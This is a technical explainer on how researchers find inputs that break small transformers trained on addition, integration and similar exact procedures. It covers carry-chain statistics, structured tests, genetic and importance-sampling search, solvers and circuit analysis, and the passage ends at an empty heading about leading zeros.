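# Searching for inputs that break transformers trained on arithmetic and algorithms

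## How a near-perfect test score can hide a wrong algorithm

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models. Researchers also train very small ones, starting from random weights, on a single exact procedure such as adding, multiplying or sorting. These small models are useful to study because ordinary code can compute the right answer to every problem, so researchers can check the model's output on any input. They can also examine the network's internals to look for the parts that produce the answer. A failing input is a valid problem that the model gets wrong, and such inputs can be very hard to find. A small transformer can add thousands of randomly drawn ten-digit numbers without a mistake and still fail on 5555555555 + 4444444448. People search for failing inputs because a test score alone can't show whether a network has learned to add or has learned something that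 matches addition on almost all inputs.

### Training a transformer to add

A transformer works on tokens, which are units of text from a fixed list. In most small arithmetic models, each digit is its own token, as are the plus sign and the equals sign. The network in *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026), for example, receives the number 349 as three tokens. Large language models often group several digits into one token, and the grouping affects how well they add. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, added long numbers more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

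The network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct token. To answer a problem, the network produces one digit, which is added to the text, and then runs again to produce the next. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained such a network, with six layers and about 10.6 million weights, on three-digit addition. Zhao and colleagues use nearly the same network.

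In each layer, attention heads bring information from other positions in the text to the current position, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found that in a two-layer model trained on addition, the first layer mostly added the two digits of each column, attention in the second layer identified the columns that needed a carry, and the last feed-forward step added the carry. The number of layers limits how many operations the network can perform one after another before it has to produce a digit.

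Two training runs with the same setup can produce different networks because each run has its own seed, the random number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a multiplication experiment in which runs with three different seeds ended with scores of 89, 80 and 78 per cent.

Those percentages are exact-match scores, which count an answer as right only if every digit is right. Counting correct tokens instead is more lenient and can make a model look much better than it is. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports both scores for transformers built so that the learned computation converts into readable Python code. The best baseline for addition got 75 per cent of the tokens right but under 3 per cent of the whole answers. Even an exact-match score can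 miss errors on long carries if the test includes too few problems that have them.

### Columns that create, pass on or stop a carry

In 147 + 255, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves 2 and carries 1. The tens give 4 + 5 = 9, and the incoming carry makes 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1 again. The hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, for a total of 402. The tens column produces a carry only because it receives one from the units.

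Every column of an addition belongs to one of three types. If its two digits sum to ten or more, it produces a carry regardless of whether it receives one. If they sum to eight or less, it never produces a carry, since even with an extra 1 the total is at most nine. If they sum to exactly nine, it produces a carry only when it receives one from the right. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) label these cases 1, 0 and U, for "uncertain", in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*.

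Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 create a carry, 10 pass one on and 45 stop it. Now let every digit of both numbers be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The units column creates a carry with probability 0.45, and each further column passes it on with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that a carry born in the units column crosses at least the next *k* columns is therefore

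0.45 × 0.1^*k*.

A carry that runs through a ten-digit addition from end to end, as in 5555555555 + 4444444448, has to cross nine columns, which gives 4.5 × 10^-10. Carries can also start further left. A ten-digit problem has 10 − *k* columns in which a chain of *k* crossings could begin, so the expected number of such chains in a test is easy to work out:

| Columns crossed (at least) | Chance, for a carry born in the units column | Expected number in 10,000 random ten-digit problems, wherever the carry starts |
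|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^-2 | 4,050 |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10^-4 | about 32 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10^-6 | about 0.2 |
| 7 | 4.5 × 10^-8 | about 0.001 |
| 9 | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 0.0000045 |

A test of ten thousand problems covers short carries thoroughly, but it has roughly a 1 in 220,000 chance of containing even one end-to-end carry.

Random tests include long carries more often in binary addition. Of the four pairs of bits, 1 + 1 creates a carry, 0 + 0 stops one, and the two mixed pairs pass it on, so the chance that a carry starts at a given position and passes through the next *k* positions is 0.25 × 0.5^*k*. Ten thousand random ten-bit additions contain about five carries that run the full length of the number, but such carries become rarer as the numbers get longer. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found that the Neural GPU, an older kind of network,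 failed on long carries, and they estimated that random tests stop revealing this failure at about 20 bits.

Other procedures also have rare cases. A model deciding which of two four-digit numbers is larger needs to compare the last digits only when the first three match, which happens in about one in 900 random pairs. Zhao and colleagues build separate training and test sets of these near-ties because uniform sampling produces so few.

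### Answers from the left and answers from the right

People add from the right, but a model that answers in ordinary notation has to produce the leading digit first. In 5555555555 + 4444444448 = 10000000003, the leading 1 exists only because of a carry that starts in the units column. Changing the final 8 to a 4 makes the answer 9999999999, with every digit different. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma in their 2023 paper that a procedure that outputs a sum from its most significant digit needs access to all the digits of both numbers from the start. The network therefore has to work out internally all the carries that affect the leading digit before it writes anything.

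When the answer is written in reverse, with the units digit first, the model has to handle only one column and one carry at a time. The answer doesn't show the carry, but the model can work it out from the previous column's digits and the answer digit just written. If that column held 5 and 4, an answer digit of 9 means no carry came in and none goes out, while a 0 means a carry came in and is passed on. A carry chain of any length therefore breaks up into identical small steps.

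In the 2023 experiments, accuracy on three-digit addition levelled off at slightly over 85 per cent with ordinary answers, even with 10,000 training examples, whereas with reversed answers it went from failure to near-perfection at around 2,500. But when Zhao and colleagues trained models to add four numbers at once, the models learned the ordinary format faster, and in both formats they got the highest digits right first. A lemma about how much information a digit requires therefore does not determine what a model will learn most easily.

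A network can also write the answer from the left with little computation. The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right that does not sum to nine. If that column sums to ten or more, there is a carry, and otherwise there is none. Nine times in ten, it is the very next column, so a network that looks only one column ahead already does well on short numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that two open language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, add this way. Looking one column ahead fails on 147 + 255, because the tens sum to nine and leave the first digit undecided between 3 and 4.

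Baeumel and colleagues predict that such a shortcut, with a 50/50 guess in the undecided cases, gets the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4 per cent of the time. This assumes that the 19 possible column sums are equally likely. Nine is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the prediction should be nearer 95 per cent. With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1 per cent and Mistral 94.6, which doesn't clearly favour either figure. The pattern of errors is better evidence for the shortcut, since both models struggled on problems whose tens column summed to nine and did well on the rest.

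Random tests are much less likely to expose a wrong adder if it looks further ahead for carries. Imagine an adder that looks six columns ahead and, if all six sum to nine, assumes that no carry is coming. This algorithm is wrong, but on ten-digit numbers it errs only when a carry crosses six columns or more, which happens in 1.8 of every million random problems. It has a 98 per cent chance of passing 10,000 random tests without an error. Yet it fails on about 180 trillion of the 10^20 possible problems, and anyone who knows that columns summing to nine pass a carry along can write one down immediately.

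### What a clean test establishes

If a model makes no errors on *N* random problems, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*N*. A model with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of making no errors, and that chance drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports a five-parameter design for AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers. The design got all 10,010 test additions right, but a test of that size cannot by itself put the bound below about 3 in 10,000. A million tests without an error would lower it to 3 in a million. A tester who draws ten-digit problems at random needs about 6.7 billion of them to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting even one end-to-end carry.

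The bound also applies only to problems drawn from the same distribution as the tests, so it doesn't cover problems that a user or an adversary picks some other way.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, measured how often faulty networks pass checks of this kind. They trained transformers to accept or reject a proposed sum of two binary numbers, with 150 networks at each of three lengths. Every network first had to pass two checks without an error. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, and each pair came with its correct sum and every version of that sum with one bit wrong. On pairs kept out of training, 1 of the 150 networks still made errors at 8 bits, 10 did at 10 bits and 44 did at 12 bits. Most of the faulty networks made only a handful of errors each. To have a 95 per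 cent chance of exposing all ten faulty 10-bit networks, a tester sampling uniformly from the 3,145,728 held-out problems would need 3,010,601 of them, although ten well-chosen problems would be enough.

Their theorem shows that no small test set can catch every faulty network. The values of any *t* input bits divide all inputs into 2^*t* blocks. For each block, one extra attention head and a little extra width are enough to build a network that matches the correct one everywhere else but goes wrong somewhere inside that block. Each test problem lies in only one block, so it can expose at most one of these faulty networks, and exposing all of them takes at least 2^*t* problems. This is a worst case over networks that could exist, for an idealised kind of attention. Training might never produce most of them, though the faulty networks in the experiment suggest that it produces some.

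Holding out part of the data for testing does little to expose a wrong algorithm if that part is drawn at random. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) tested a simple baseline on two-digit addition. The baseline stores every column step in the training problems (two digits and an incoming carry, with the resulting digit and outgoing carry) and assembles its answers from those steps. It scored 100 per cent on a random 80/20 split but zero on a split that withheld sustained carries from training.

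The remedy is a structured test set, built to contain the patterns that random drawing misses. Recent work has begun to report scores on both kinds of test. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives one score for random problems and a stricter one that also requires perfect results on pairs of repeated-digit numbers, such as 7777 and 5555. However, a structured test covers only the structure its designer put in. When two repeated-digit numbers of equal length are added, every column contains the same two digits, so no carry ever crosses a column that sums to nine. A tester who used only repeated digits would therefore miss problems such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, where the carry from the last column crosses all the others. The paper does not depend on the test alone, since it also extracts the learned rules from the networks and proves them correct.

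### Three explanations of a failure

A failing input has three competing explanations. The network may lack a step of the algorithm, meaning that no component computes it. The training data may have contained too few problems of that kind for the network to learn them (undersampling). Or the network may have the step but fail on an isolated input while handling nearly identical ones correctly (a scattered error).

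"Missing step" covers two situations with different remedies. In one, the architecture cannot learn the step in this answer format, whatever data it is trained on. In the other, it would have learned the step in the same format from different data. In their 2026 paper on readable programs, Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between what an architecture can express and what training finds. Building a network by hand shows only what the architecture can express. For instance, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) sketches a two-layer transformer that adds decimal numbers with their digits reversed, which shows that suitable weights exist but not whether training would find them.

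Whether a step is out of reach also depends on the method of adding. The hand-written program in *ALTA* (2024) handles one column per layer and needs *N* + 2 layers for *N*-digit numbers, or twelve for ten digits. Other methods can work out carries in parallel, because the carry out of two neighbouring stretches of columns depends only on the left stretch, unless each of its columns sums to nine, in which case it depends on the right one. Quirke and colleagues included many long carries in the training data and trained two-layer networks to add numbers of up to 15 digits from the left. Most of these networks made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

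If a step is out of a model's reach, the model should fail on every problem that requires it, in every seed. The errors should persist when the training data are full of such problems, and disappear when the experimenter adds a layer or reverses the answer's digits. If changing the data alone removes them, the model was able to learn the step. Showing that the step had been missing requires examining the original network, before retraining, and finding no component that performs it. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer model that answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The carry from the units reached the tens but went no further, which is how a network would behave if it could carry across only one column.

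Researchers can test whether undersampling caused a model's errors by raising the share of the rare kind of problem in the training data while keeping the architecture, format and total number of examples the same. If it did, the model should then make fewer errors on problems of that kind that it never saw in training. A control run with an equal amount of ordinary extra data should show no such gain. Lee and colleagues give an unusually clear example from a counting task, in which the model reports how often each symbol in its input occurs. Their program scored 100 per cent on sampled tests but answered six for a row of seven 4s. The extracted code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but it had no label for seven because no training example had required that answer.

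This account overlaps with the learnable kind of missing step, because a network can lack a component as a result of seeing too few examples that need it. An experiment that adds data and finds a higher score therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations. Only one of them applies when a network has the machinery for carries of moderate length but applies it unreliably to long ones, or when it lacks a step that the training data constantly required.

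When errors are scattered, testing similar problems can help explain them. For example, a model might fail on 5555555555 + 4444444448. Replacing one 5 + 4 column with 6 + 3 leaves every column type, every carry and the answer unchanged. If the model solves that version and dozens like it, it can carry across nine columns, so something else must have caused the failure. Failures that occur on different problems when the seed changes also suggest that the cause is not an inability to carry that far.

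The pattern of scores can also hint at the cause of the errors. A network that cannot pass a carry beyond some distance should do well up to that distance and badly past it. Independent slips would instead make accuracy fall gradually. Bie and colleagues modelled the carrying errors of 2025 language models as a small chance *p* of a slip at each column where the sum is a borderline nine or ten. The chance of a correct answer is then (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* such columns, or 86 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 15. The fit was often close, though several models slipped less at the last such column than the formula predicts. A gradual decline is not conclusive evidence of independent slips, because undersampling could also produce one. Under uniform sampling, each additional column in a carry chain makes the training examples ten times rarer.

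## Ways of finding the inputs that fail

Deciding between these explanations requires many failing inputs, and random sampling finds very few. Ordinary code can check every answer, so the hard part is choosing which problems to try. Researchers use five main methods.

| Method | What the searcher needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Building families of problems by hand | Knowledge of the algorithm and its hard cases | Failures outside the chosen families |
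| Guided search | An automatic checker, a way to alter problems and a score to rank them | Failures that the score gives no hint of |
| Testing every input | A range small enough to run in full | Failures outside that range |
| Solver search | An exact translation of the network into logic | Nothing within the range if the solver finishes, but often it does not |
| Predicting failures from a circuit | An understanding of the relevant part of the network | Failures that arise in other parts |

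### Families built by hand

The easiest method is to work out where the algorithm is hardest and write problems of that kind. Price and colleagues did this in 2016 with Neural GPUs that answered more than 99 per cent of long random problems correctly. They tried long carries, very symmetric numbers, and pairs of numbers whose product is a large power of the base, or one less. The networks failed much more often on these problems than on random ones. Results next to a power of ten are worth testing because 999...9 and 1000...0 differ by one but share no digits, so a single wrong carry can make the whole answer wrong.

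Leading zeros exposed a different weakness. One network solved 2 × 2 but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. It got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded this way. These products involve almost no carrying, but the inputs are unlike random 100-digit numbers, which almost never begin with a long row of zeros.

A model can do far better on random problems than on chosen ones. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by Papazov and colleagues, reports that the Neural GPU's binary addition and multiplication both extend to at least 2,000 digits by a probabilistic standard. By a robust standard, which a model can fail because of structured inputs, they extend to at most 20 digits for addition and 8 for multiplication. The paper's own models, which are not transformers, made no errors on long symmetric inputs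 at any length the researchers could test.

A family of problems is useful only if it contains the difficulty it is named for, and several published test sets fall short of this. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts 1,000 additions into six categories, mostly by length. Its example of an "extreme" problem is 1,234,567,890 + 9,876,543,210. Every column of that sum except the last adds up to exactly ten, so each produces a carry whether or not it receives one, and a network that looks only one column ahead would get the sum right.

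The hard-carry test of Zhao and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem. They required the largest possible carry out of every column, as in 999 + 999 = 1998, where every column again creates its own carry. About 70 per cent of the three-digit pairs that meet this requirement have no column that sums to nine, so they don't test whether the network can pass a carry along. Zhao and colleagues also built two other sets, one with closely related operands and one with sums near multiples of 1,000. Their models all scored above 97 per cent on ordinary problems and stayed generally accurate on the three sets. Accuracy fell as the number of operands rose from two to four, especially on the hard carries and the sums near multiples of 1,000.

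*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) controls the length of the chain directly, testing 32-digit addition on 10,000 ordinary problems and another 500 for each minimum chain length. It defines chain length as the longest run of columns that sum to nine. This is a much better design, but such a run matters only if a carry enters it. For example, 5555555555 + 4444444444 has a chain of ten by this measure but no carries. Testers can pair each problem that has a long carry with a near-copy in which no carry enters the run. A network that fails only when the carry enters has a problem with carrying, while one that fails on both versions may be reacting to the unusual digits.

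Scores on hand-picked problems should also be reported separately from scores on random ones. In the AdderBoard contest for small adders, Papailiopoulos checks every entry on 10 hand-picked problems, including the longest carry chains, and on 10,000 random pairs. The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with the same mix of problems. Its *About the Addition Competition* sets the pass mark at 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so a network could fail all 10 hand-picked problems and 100 others and still qualify.

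Testing only a sensibly chosen family of inputs can still miss a faulty network entirely. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, whose networks judged whether a proposed binary sum was correct, narrowed their tests to the correct sum and the three wrong sums that differ from it in one of the top three bits. At 10 bits, this cut the number of test problems by two thirds and kept 90 per cent of those on which faulty networks erred. At 12 bits, it kept 80 per cent of them, but one of the 44 faulty networks made no errors anywhere in the narrower set.

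### SAGGA, a genetic search for failures

Guided search relies less on the designer's foresight and more on trial and error. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early and unusually thorough example, a genetic algorithm called SAGGA. It searched for failures in a six-layer transformer that Lample and Charton had trained in 2019 to do symbolic integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. The network produced a ranked list of candidate answers for each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of the top ten was right. By that measure, it scored between 95.6 and 99.6 per cent on three test sets.

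Integration suits this kind of search because differentiating an answer is much easier than finding it. Welleck and colleagues differentiated each answer with SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, and checked whether the result equalled the original problem. This check is less reliable than the one for addition because SymPy sometimes runs out of time and can fail to recognise that two formulas are equal. The researchers counted timeouts as correct in nearly all the experiments, while a failure to recognise equal formulas would count a right answer as a failure. They left out hyperbolic functions because SymPy handled them badly.

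SAGGA treats each problem as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers or variables at the tips. With its default settings it works as follows:

1. Start from a few simple problems: 1, *x*, *x* + 1 and *x*² + *x* + 1.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies by changing random parts of the trees, for instance replacing a number, swapping an operation or adding a term. Each copy has to remain a valid formula.
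3. Run the network on each copy. A copy scores zero if the network's top answer is right. Otherwise it scores one divided by its length, so short failures score highest.
4. Save the copies that score above a threshold in an archive.
5. Group the candidates into ten clusters of similar problems and take the highest-scoring members of each cluster as the next starting set, 100 problems in all.
6. Repeat until the archive holds 1,000 failures.

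The clustering keeps the search from filling the archive with variants of one failure. Each round took about four minutes on a single graphics card. The researchers could change the score or the permitted alterations to direct the search towards particular kinds of problems, such as those of a certain length or those close to ones the network had solved.

They also built families by hand. They took simple functions, filled in random whole-number coefficients up to 100, and recorded how often the network failed:

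| Function to integrate | Top answer wrong (%) | None of the top 10 right (%) | None of the top 50 right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kx* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *k* ln(*mx*) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *kx*^42 | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| *k* exp(*mx*) | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| *k* sin(*mx*) | 29.7 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| *k* cos(*mx*) | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| *k* tan(*mx*) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 |

These are textbook exercises, and the network could solve integrals that conventional algebra software cannot. It integrated 26*x*^42 correctly as (26/43)*x*^43 but gave 8*x*^43 for 88*x*^42, where the answer is (88/43)*x*^43. Small changes to harder problems also caused errors. When the researchers multiplied validation problems that the network had solved by a whole number, its top answer was wrong 16.3 per cent of the time. The failure rate was 15 per cent when they added two solved problems together and 79.2 per cent when they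 added four, although the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

Welleck and colleagues then ran SAGGA from nine simple polynomials and nine simple trigonometric formulas, allowing it to change only the numbers. Each run collected 1,000 failures in four rounds. Many were nearly identical to problems that the network solved. The network integrated 13 cos(18*x*) but not 13 cos(19*x*), and 2*x*^42 + 21 but not 2*x*^42 + 22. It even failed on some constants. It integrated −103 correctly, but for −104 it produced a formula that simplifies to −48*x* − 625 instead of −104*x*.

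Four rounds of 1,000 copies contain at most 4,000 problems, so at least a quarter of the problems tried must have been failures. Random coefficients would have exposed such a common weakness almost at once, as the hand-built families did. The genetic search was more useful for the variety of failures it found, including kinds that nobody had written a template for. Its results give little evidence that such a search can find failures as rare as a carry across nine columns.

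### Problems with no available answer

With all alterations allowed, SAGGA soon found kinds of problems that the network had not trained on. One was 169 sin(4*x*)/*x*, whose integral requires a special function called the sine integral, which the training data did not include. Many others were built on *x*^*x*, which has no known integral in terms of standard functions. Welleck and colleagues call these problems "exploits" and present them as gaps in the training distribution.

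Problems with no integral in ordinary functions are poor evidence about whether the network had learned to integrate, because it had no right answer to give. A checker that only marks answers wrong can't separate these problems from real failures. Some of the failures that the paper lists as near neighbours of solved problems have the same defect. One replaces tan(*x*) with tan(17*x*²) in a formula the network could integrate, but tan(17*x*²) has no integral in ordinary functions. One of the exploits, however, is a fair problem. The formula 1/(*x*^48(3*x* + 2)^49) has an ordinary integral, as every ratio of polynomials does, and the network produced an output that never ended.

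When testing integration, a searcher can avoid impossible problems by choosing a formula and using its derivative as the problem, which guarantees that an answer exists. Addition does not need this precaution, because any two whole numbers have a sum. An unrestricted search could still reach numbers longer than any in training, and a failure on those would be weak evidence about how the network handles the lengths it was trained on.

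### Did the integrator lack a division step?

The functions the network struggled to integrate all require dividing by a number other than two. Integrating *kx*^42 requires dividing by 43, and integrating the exponential and trigonometric functions requires dividing by *m*. The network never failed on *kx*, which requires dividing by two, or on *k* ln(*mx*), which only requires copying the two coefficients into a fixed template. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the network had not perfectly learned to divide.

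The network's successes suggest that it had learned some division step beyond a special rule for two. It integrated more than half of the multiples of *x*^42 correctly, and it turned 30 cos(39*x*) into (10/13) sin(39*x*), with the fraction correctly reduced. It didn't need to reduce fractions, since the checker accepts any equivalent form. To integrate 88*x*^42, it only had to copy the 88 and write 43 underneath, as it had done with 26.

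The longer candidate lists are weak evidence that the network could divide. For *kx*^42, the share of problems without a right answer falls from 45.5 per cent with one candidate to zero with 50, but a list of 50 guesses with varying numbers may contain the right one by luck. Welleck and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind lists of 500 candidates for the exponential problems. When a list contained a right answer, it was often near the bottom, where the last candidate had a probability of about 0.0000035. The top candidate averaged about 0.92, so the network gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

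Two explanations remain possible. The network may have had a general method of writing quotients that often failed. Or it may have had no such method and instead memorised many particular fractions from training, in which case the division step really was missing and the memorised fractions hid this. The coefficients themselves were familiar, since 99.4 per cent of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the training data were at most 100. Particular combinations, such as 88 with *x*^42, could still have been rare, and Welleck and colleagues suspect that the training data covered each type of problem too thinly. If the network relied on memory, its failures should fall mostly on the rarest combinations, but failing inputs from one trained network cannot settle the question alone. Searching the network's internals for a component that forms quotients would be a more direct test.

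### Steering towards rarer failures

SAGGA in its original form would have trouble finding 5555555555 + 4444444448. Every problem that the network solves scores zero, so a chain of six columns scores the same as a chain of two, even though it is closer to a failure. The alterations are also unsuitable, because changing any one digit in a column that sums to nine breaks the chain. The search would have to change both digits together, for example from 5 + 4 to 6 + 3. A better score would be the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, which may start to fall before the network's answer becomes wrong.

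Another approach is importance sampling, which still draws inputs at random but from a distribution that favours suspect ones, then weights each input to correct for how much it was favoured. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used it to estimate how often small transformers produce outputs too rare to observe with ordinary sampling.

Ten-digit addition shows how much this can help. Suppose that a tester leaves the units column alone but makes each of the other nine columns sum to nine with probability 0.8 instead of 0.1. A carry then runs from end to end in

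0.45 × 0.8^9 ≈ 0.06

of the problems, or about one in 17. Each of these was (0.8/0.1)^9, or about 134 million, times less likely under the original distribution, so it receives a weight of one in 134 million. Multiplying 0.06 by that weight gives back the true frequency of 4.5 × 10^-10. The tester gets plenty of failing inputs and also an estimate of how often a random user would meet one, which neither hand-built families nor SAGGA provide.

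Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with a method that extrapolates from the scores the network gives to its possible outputs. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain random drawing. They tested the methods on tokens output by small language models, so the result doesn't show how well importance sampling works on arithmetic. Importance sampling also helps only if it draws the failing inputs more often than plain random drawing does. The distribution above would make failures on numbers with many leading zeros even harder to find.

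### Testing every input, or proving that none fails

If the problem is small enough, the searcher can test every input. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and a million from 0 to 999, and a small network can be run on all of them. This gives a complete list of failures, which no other method guarantees without a proof. Exhaustive testing is impractical for ten-digit addition, which has 10^20 pairs and would take about three million years at a million pairs a second.

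Enumerating carry patterns takes far less computation than enumerating numbers. With three types of column, a ten-digit addition has 3^10 = 59,049 patterns. One problem for each pattern covers every possible arrangement of carries, and a hundred for each makes 5.9 million problems, which is still practical. This would catch any failure that depends only on the carries. It could miss failures that depend on the particular digits, which would count as scattered errors.

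A solver such as Z3 can sometimes check a whole range of inputs without running the network on each one. The searcher translates the network's computation into logical formulas and adds the condition that the output is wrong. The solver then either finds an input that satisfies all of these constraints or proves that none exists. The proof applies to the network only if the translation is accurate, and a reported failure needs to be checked on the network itself. Lee and colleagues applied a solver to readable programs extracted from transformers and ran each program on every failure the solver reported.

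The solver's running time rises steeply with input length. For one of Lee and colleagues' counting tasks, it took about 100 minutes on inputs of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours on inputs of eight. They then ran the program on every input of that length, which was feasible because there are only 279,936. An ordinary transformer is harder to translate than these programs because its attention combines information from many positions using real-valued weights.

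### Predicting failures from a circuit

If researchers know how a network computes its answer, they can work out which inputs must make it fail and test only those. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each part of the network had few connections. They then stripped the network down to the parts needed for a chosen task.

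One task was to close a list with the right number of brackets, one for a flat list and two for a nested one. The circuit they found has three steps. A detector responds to every opening bracket. An attention head then averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and the network uses this average to measure nesting depth. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold, and the network writes two closing brackets if the average is above it.

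An average is a poor substitute for a count. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, but the same two among 200 tokens average 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 produced by a single bracket among 20. From this Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of failing input:

- Unmatched opening brackets earlier in the text should raise the average and make a flat list look nested. The researchers put such brackets in a code comment before a flat list, and the network closed the list with two brackets.
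- A very long nested list should dilute the average and look flat. The full network, not just the stripped-down circuit, duly closed long nested lists with one bracket, and its errors tracked the strength of the internal signal for depth.

The long lists also fooled ordinary transformers of similar ability, whose circuits the team had not traced for this task. This is good evidence that the weakness does not come from the sparse training, although it doesn't prove that the other networks compute the same average. The explanation also gives a specific cause, which a list of failures could not. The sparsely trained network detects brackets well enough, but it has no step that corrects for the length of the text.

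These networks learned from Python code in general rather than from a single exact procedure, so the work is more a demonstration of the method than a finding about arithmetic. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability. The simple account of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, so it would not predict failures that arise in them.

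A searcher can also guess the rule a model follows and test inputs where that rule would give a wrong answer. Baeumel and colleagues guessed that the model looks only one column ahead for carries, and that guess was enough to lead them to errors where it predicted them. They then helped to explain the errors by locating a circuit that supplies information about carries from the next column, and confirmed its role by intervening on it.

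Finding the circuit first can be much harder in a large network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for where a language model stores the carry in four-digit problems. The researchers trained a procedure to swap part of the model's internal activity between two problems that differed in the carry entering one column. If that part held the carry, the swap should have changed the answer digit to match. On 64 held-out pairs, it did so once (1.6 per cent) in a version of the model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and eight times (12.5 per cent) in the fully trained version.

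## The case that failures reveal a missing step

If a network lacks a step of the algorithm, its errors should begin at a definite point and appear in nearly every training run. The Neural GPU, a convolutional network rather than a transformer, comes close to this pattern. Researchers have also found supporting evidence inside pretrained language models, which have a mechanism for handling a carry from the next column but very little that handles carries from further away.

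### How far a Neural GPU can carry

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, which writes the whole problem into a grid of numbers and then repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours with the same learned rule. The number of rounds equals the number of symbols in the problem, so longer problems get more computation. Each round can move a carry at least one column, so there are enough rounds for it to cross the whole number. A Neural GPU should therefore not run out of steps on a long carry, as a transformer with a fixed number of layers might.

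Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. If the test numbers were random, they tested length much more severely than carrying. The longest carry in a random 2,000-bit addition typically crosses about nine columns, and only about one such addition in 2,100 has a carry that crosses 20.

Price and colleagues trained larger versions that also worked in decimal. Their adders got more than 99 per cent of random 100-digit problems entirely right. But most decimal models became unreliable when a carry ran for more than about six columns, and binary models typically failed beyond 20.

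The researchers then added long carries to the training data, but none could travel more than 20 columns because the training numbers had 20 digits. The resulting networks usually handled carries of 20 columns but not of 30. They also handled random 100-digit problems, so the failures came from the length of the carry rather than the length of the numbers. The schoolbook rule works the same way in every column, so these networks had not learned it in a general form.

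One possible explanation is that the carry signal fades. The cells hold real numbers, not digits, and small losses could build up until the carry no longer changes the next column. The Neural GPU clips values that pass a threshold, which is meant to make the computation more "digital" and might help prevent this. When Price and colleagues removed the clipping, the share of training runs that scored above 99 per cent on longer problems fell from 41 to 29 per cent in small networks and from 53 to 45 per cent in larger ones. Those figures are averages over 13 tasks and don't measure the effect on carries specifically, so fading remains a guess.

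### The few seeds that carried further

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50 per cent. For 94 per cent of the networks, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5 per cent reached at least 33 digits, with the best reaching 112, and almost none fell between the two groups.

This gap is the best evidence in the study for a missing step. If all the networks had used the same method and differed only in how well they learned it, some should have failed at 15 or 20 digits. The gap suggests that about one network in 18 found a different way to carry. But even the best network eventually failed, so none is known to have found a rule that works for numbers of any length.

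The successful seeds also show that the architecture can represent carries much longer than nine digits, so the other networks lacked something they could have learned. Training more networks and keeping the best is still a poor remedy. Price and colleagues estimate that it would take 200 million runs to find one that carries across 1,000 digits. Their figures for 33, 52 and 112 digits suggest a number closer to one to three million, which is still far too many.

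A shortage of long carries in the training data could explain why most networks failed at the carry length they did. Kaiser and Sutskever used about 10,000 random problems for each length up to 20. A decimal training set of that size would contain about five carries that cross five or more columns, and quite possibly none that cross six. If Price and colleagues used a similar amount, most of their networks failed at about the point where the examples ran out. The same shortage could explain the failure on carries of 30 columns, which were longer than any in training.

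### Zeros in front of a number

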